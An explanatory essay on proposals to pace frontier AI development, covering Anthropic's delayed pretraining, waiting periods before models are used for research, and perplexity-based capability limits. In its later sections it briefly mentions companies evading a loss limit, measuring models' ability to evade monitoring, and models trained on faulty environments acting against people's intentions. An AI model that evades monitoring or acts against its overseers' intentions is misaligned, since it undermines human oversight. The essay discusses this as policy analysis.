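On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

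The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls this probably a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, which will benefit the model they start in January.

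A six-week delay to a model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of research. If it would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days. The 6% is only an illustration and does not come from the AI Futures Project's model. The effect of a delay depends on how much the next model speeds up research, which also determines whether progress can accelerate by itself. A six-week delay would therefore matter much more in a self-sustaining acceleration than it does now.

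Amodei's description and the AI Futures Project's estimate are therefore compatible. Six weeks may be a long time for a company trying to release its model before a competitor, but make little difference to when somebody first builds a dangerous one. Anthropic may also have slowed itself in other ways. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Unlike delaying a single training run, this reduces the amount of capabilities research.

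### Waiting before using a new model for research

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, a measure aimed directly at the feedback loop. Amodei proposes that legislation set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer figures rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these delays are medians of very wide ranges.

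These delays are longer than the one from Anthropic's postponed training run because the rule applies again with each new model, and each model would have contributed more to research than the last. In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the time between generations but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, so it slows the loop without removing it. In the earlier example, with six months between models, adding a three-month wait to each generation lowers the maximum growth of the extra progress from 44% a year to about 28%.

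### Limits on how capable models may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, rather than a delay. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but before passing each one they would have to show that they had enough safeguards. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

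OpenAI prefers to measure progress by perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which its published loss figures are based. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a limit on training compute, a perplexity limit would account for gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who argues that much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. If efficiency triples in a year, a company can stay within a fixed compute limit and still build a model that would have needed three times as much compute the year before.

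Anthropic's Jared Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through. It would also have done little about the speed-up of 2024.

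Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A company that obeyed the limit honestly might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

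These objections are strong against using perplexity alone but weaker against Pachocki's plan, which includes other measurements. Kaplan adds a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI R&D. The last is closest to what a limit on acceleration needs, but it is the hardest to measure, as the disputes over uplift at Anthropic show.

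### Slowing down together

Any company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to one that doesn't. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories think it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, and want the option to slow down before they know.

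Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. But the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's training delay is some evidence against that view, since the company gave up time in a close race, but the small estimated effect on dangerous capabilities weakens that evidence.

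*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) aims to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland also prefers limiting the compute used for AI R&D to limiting individual models. Lifland's reason is that making superintelligence safe may take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.
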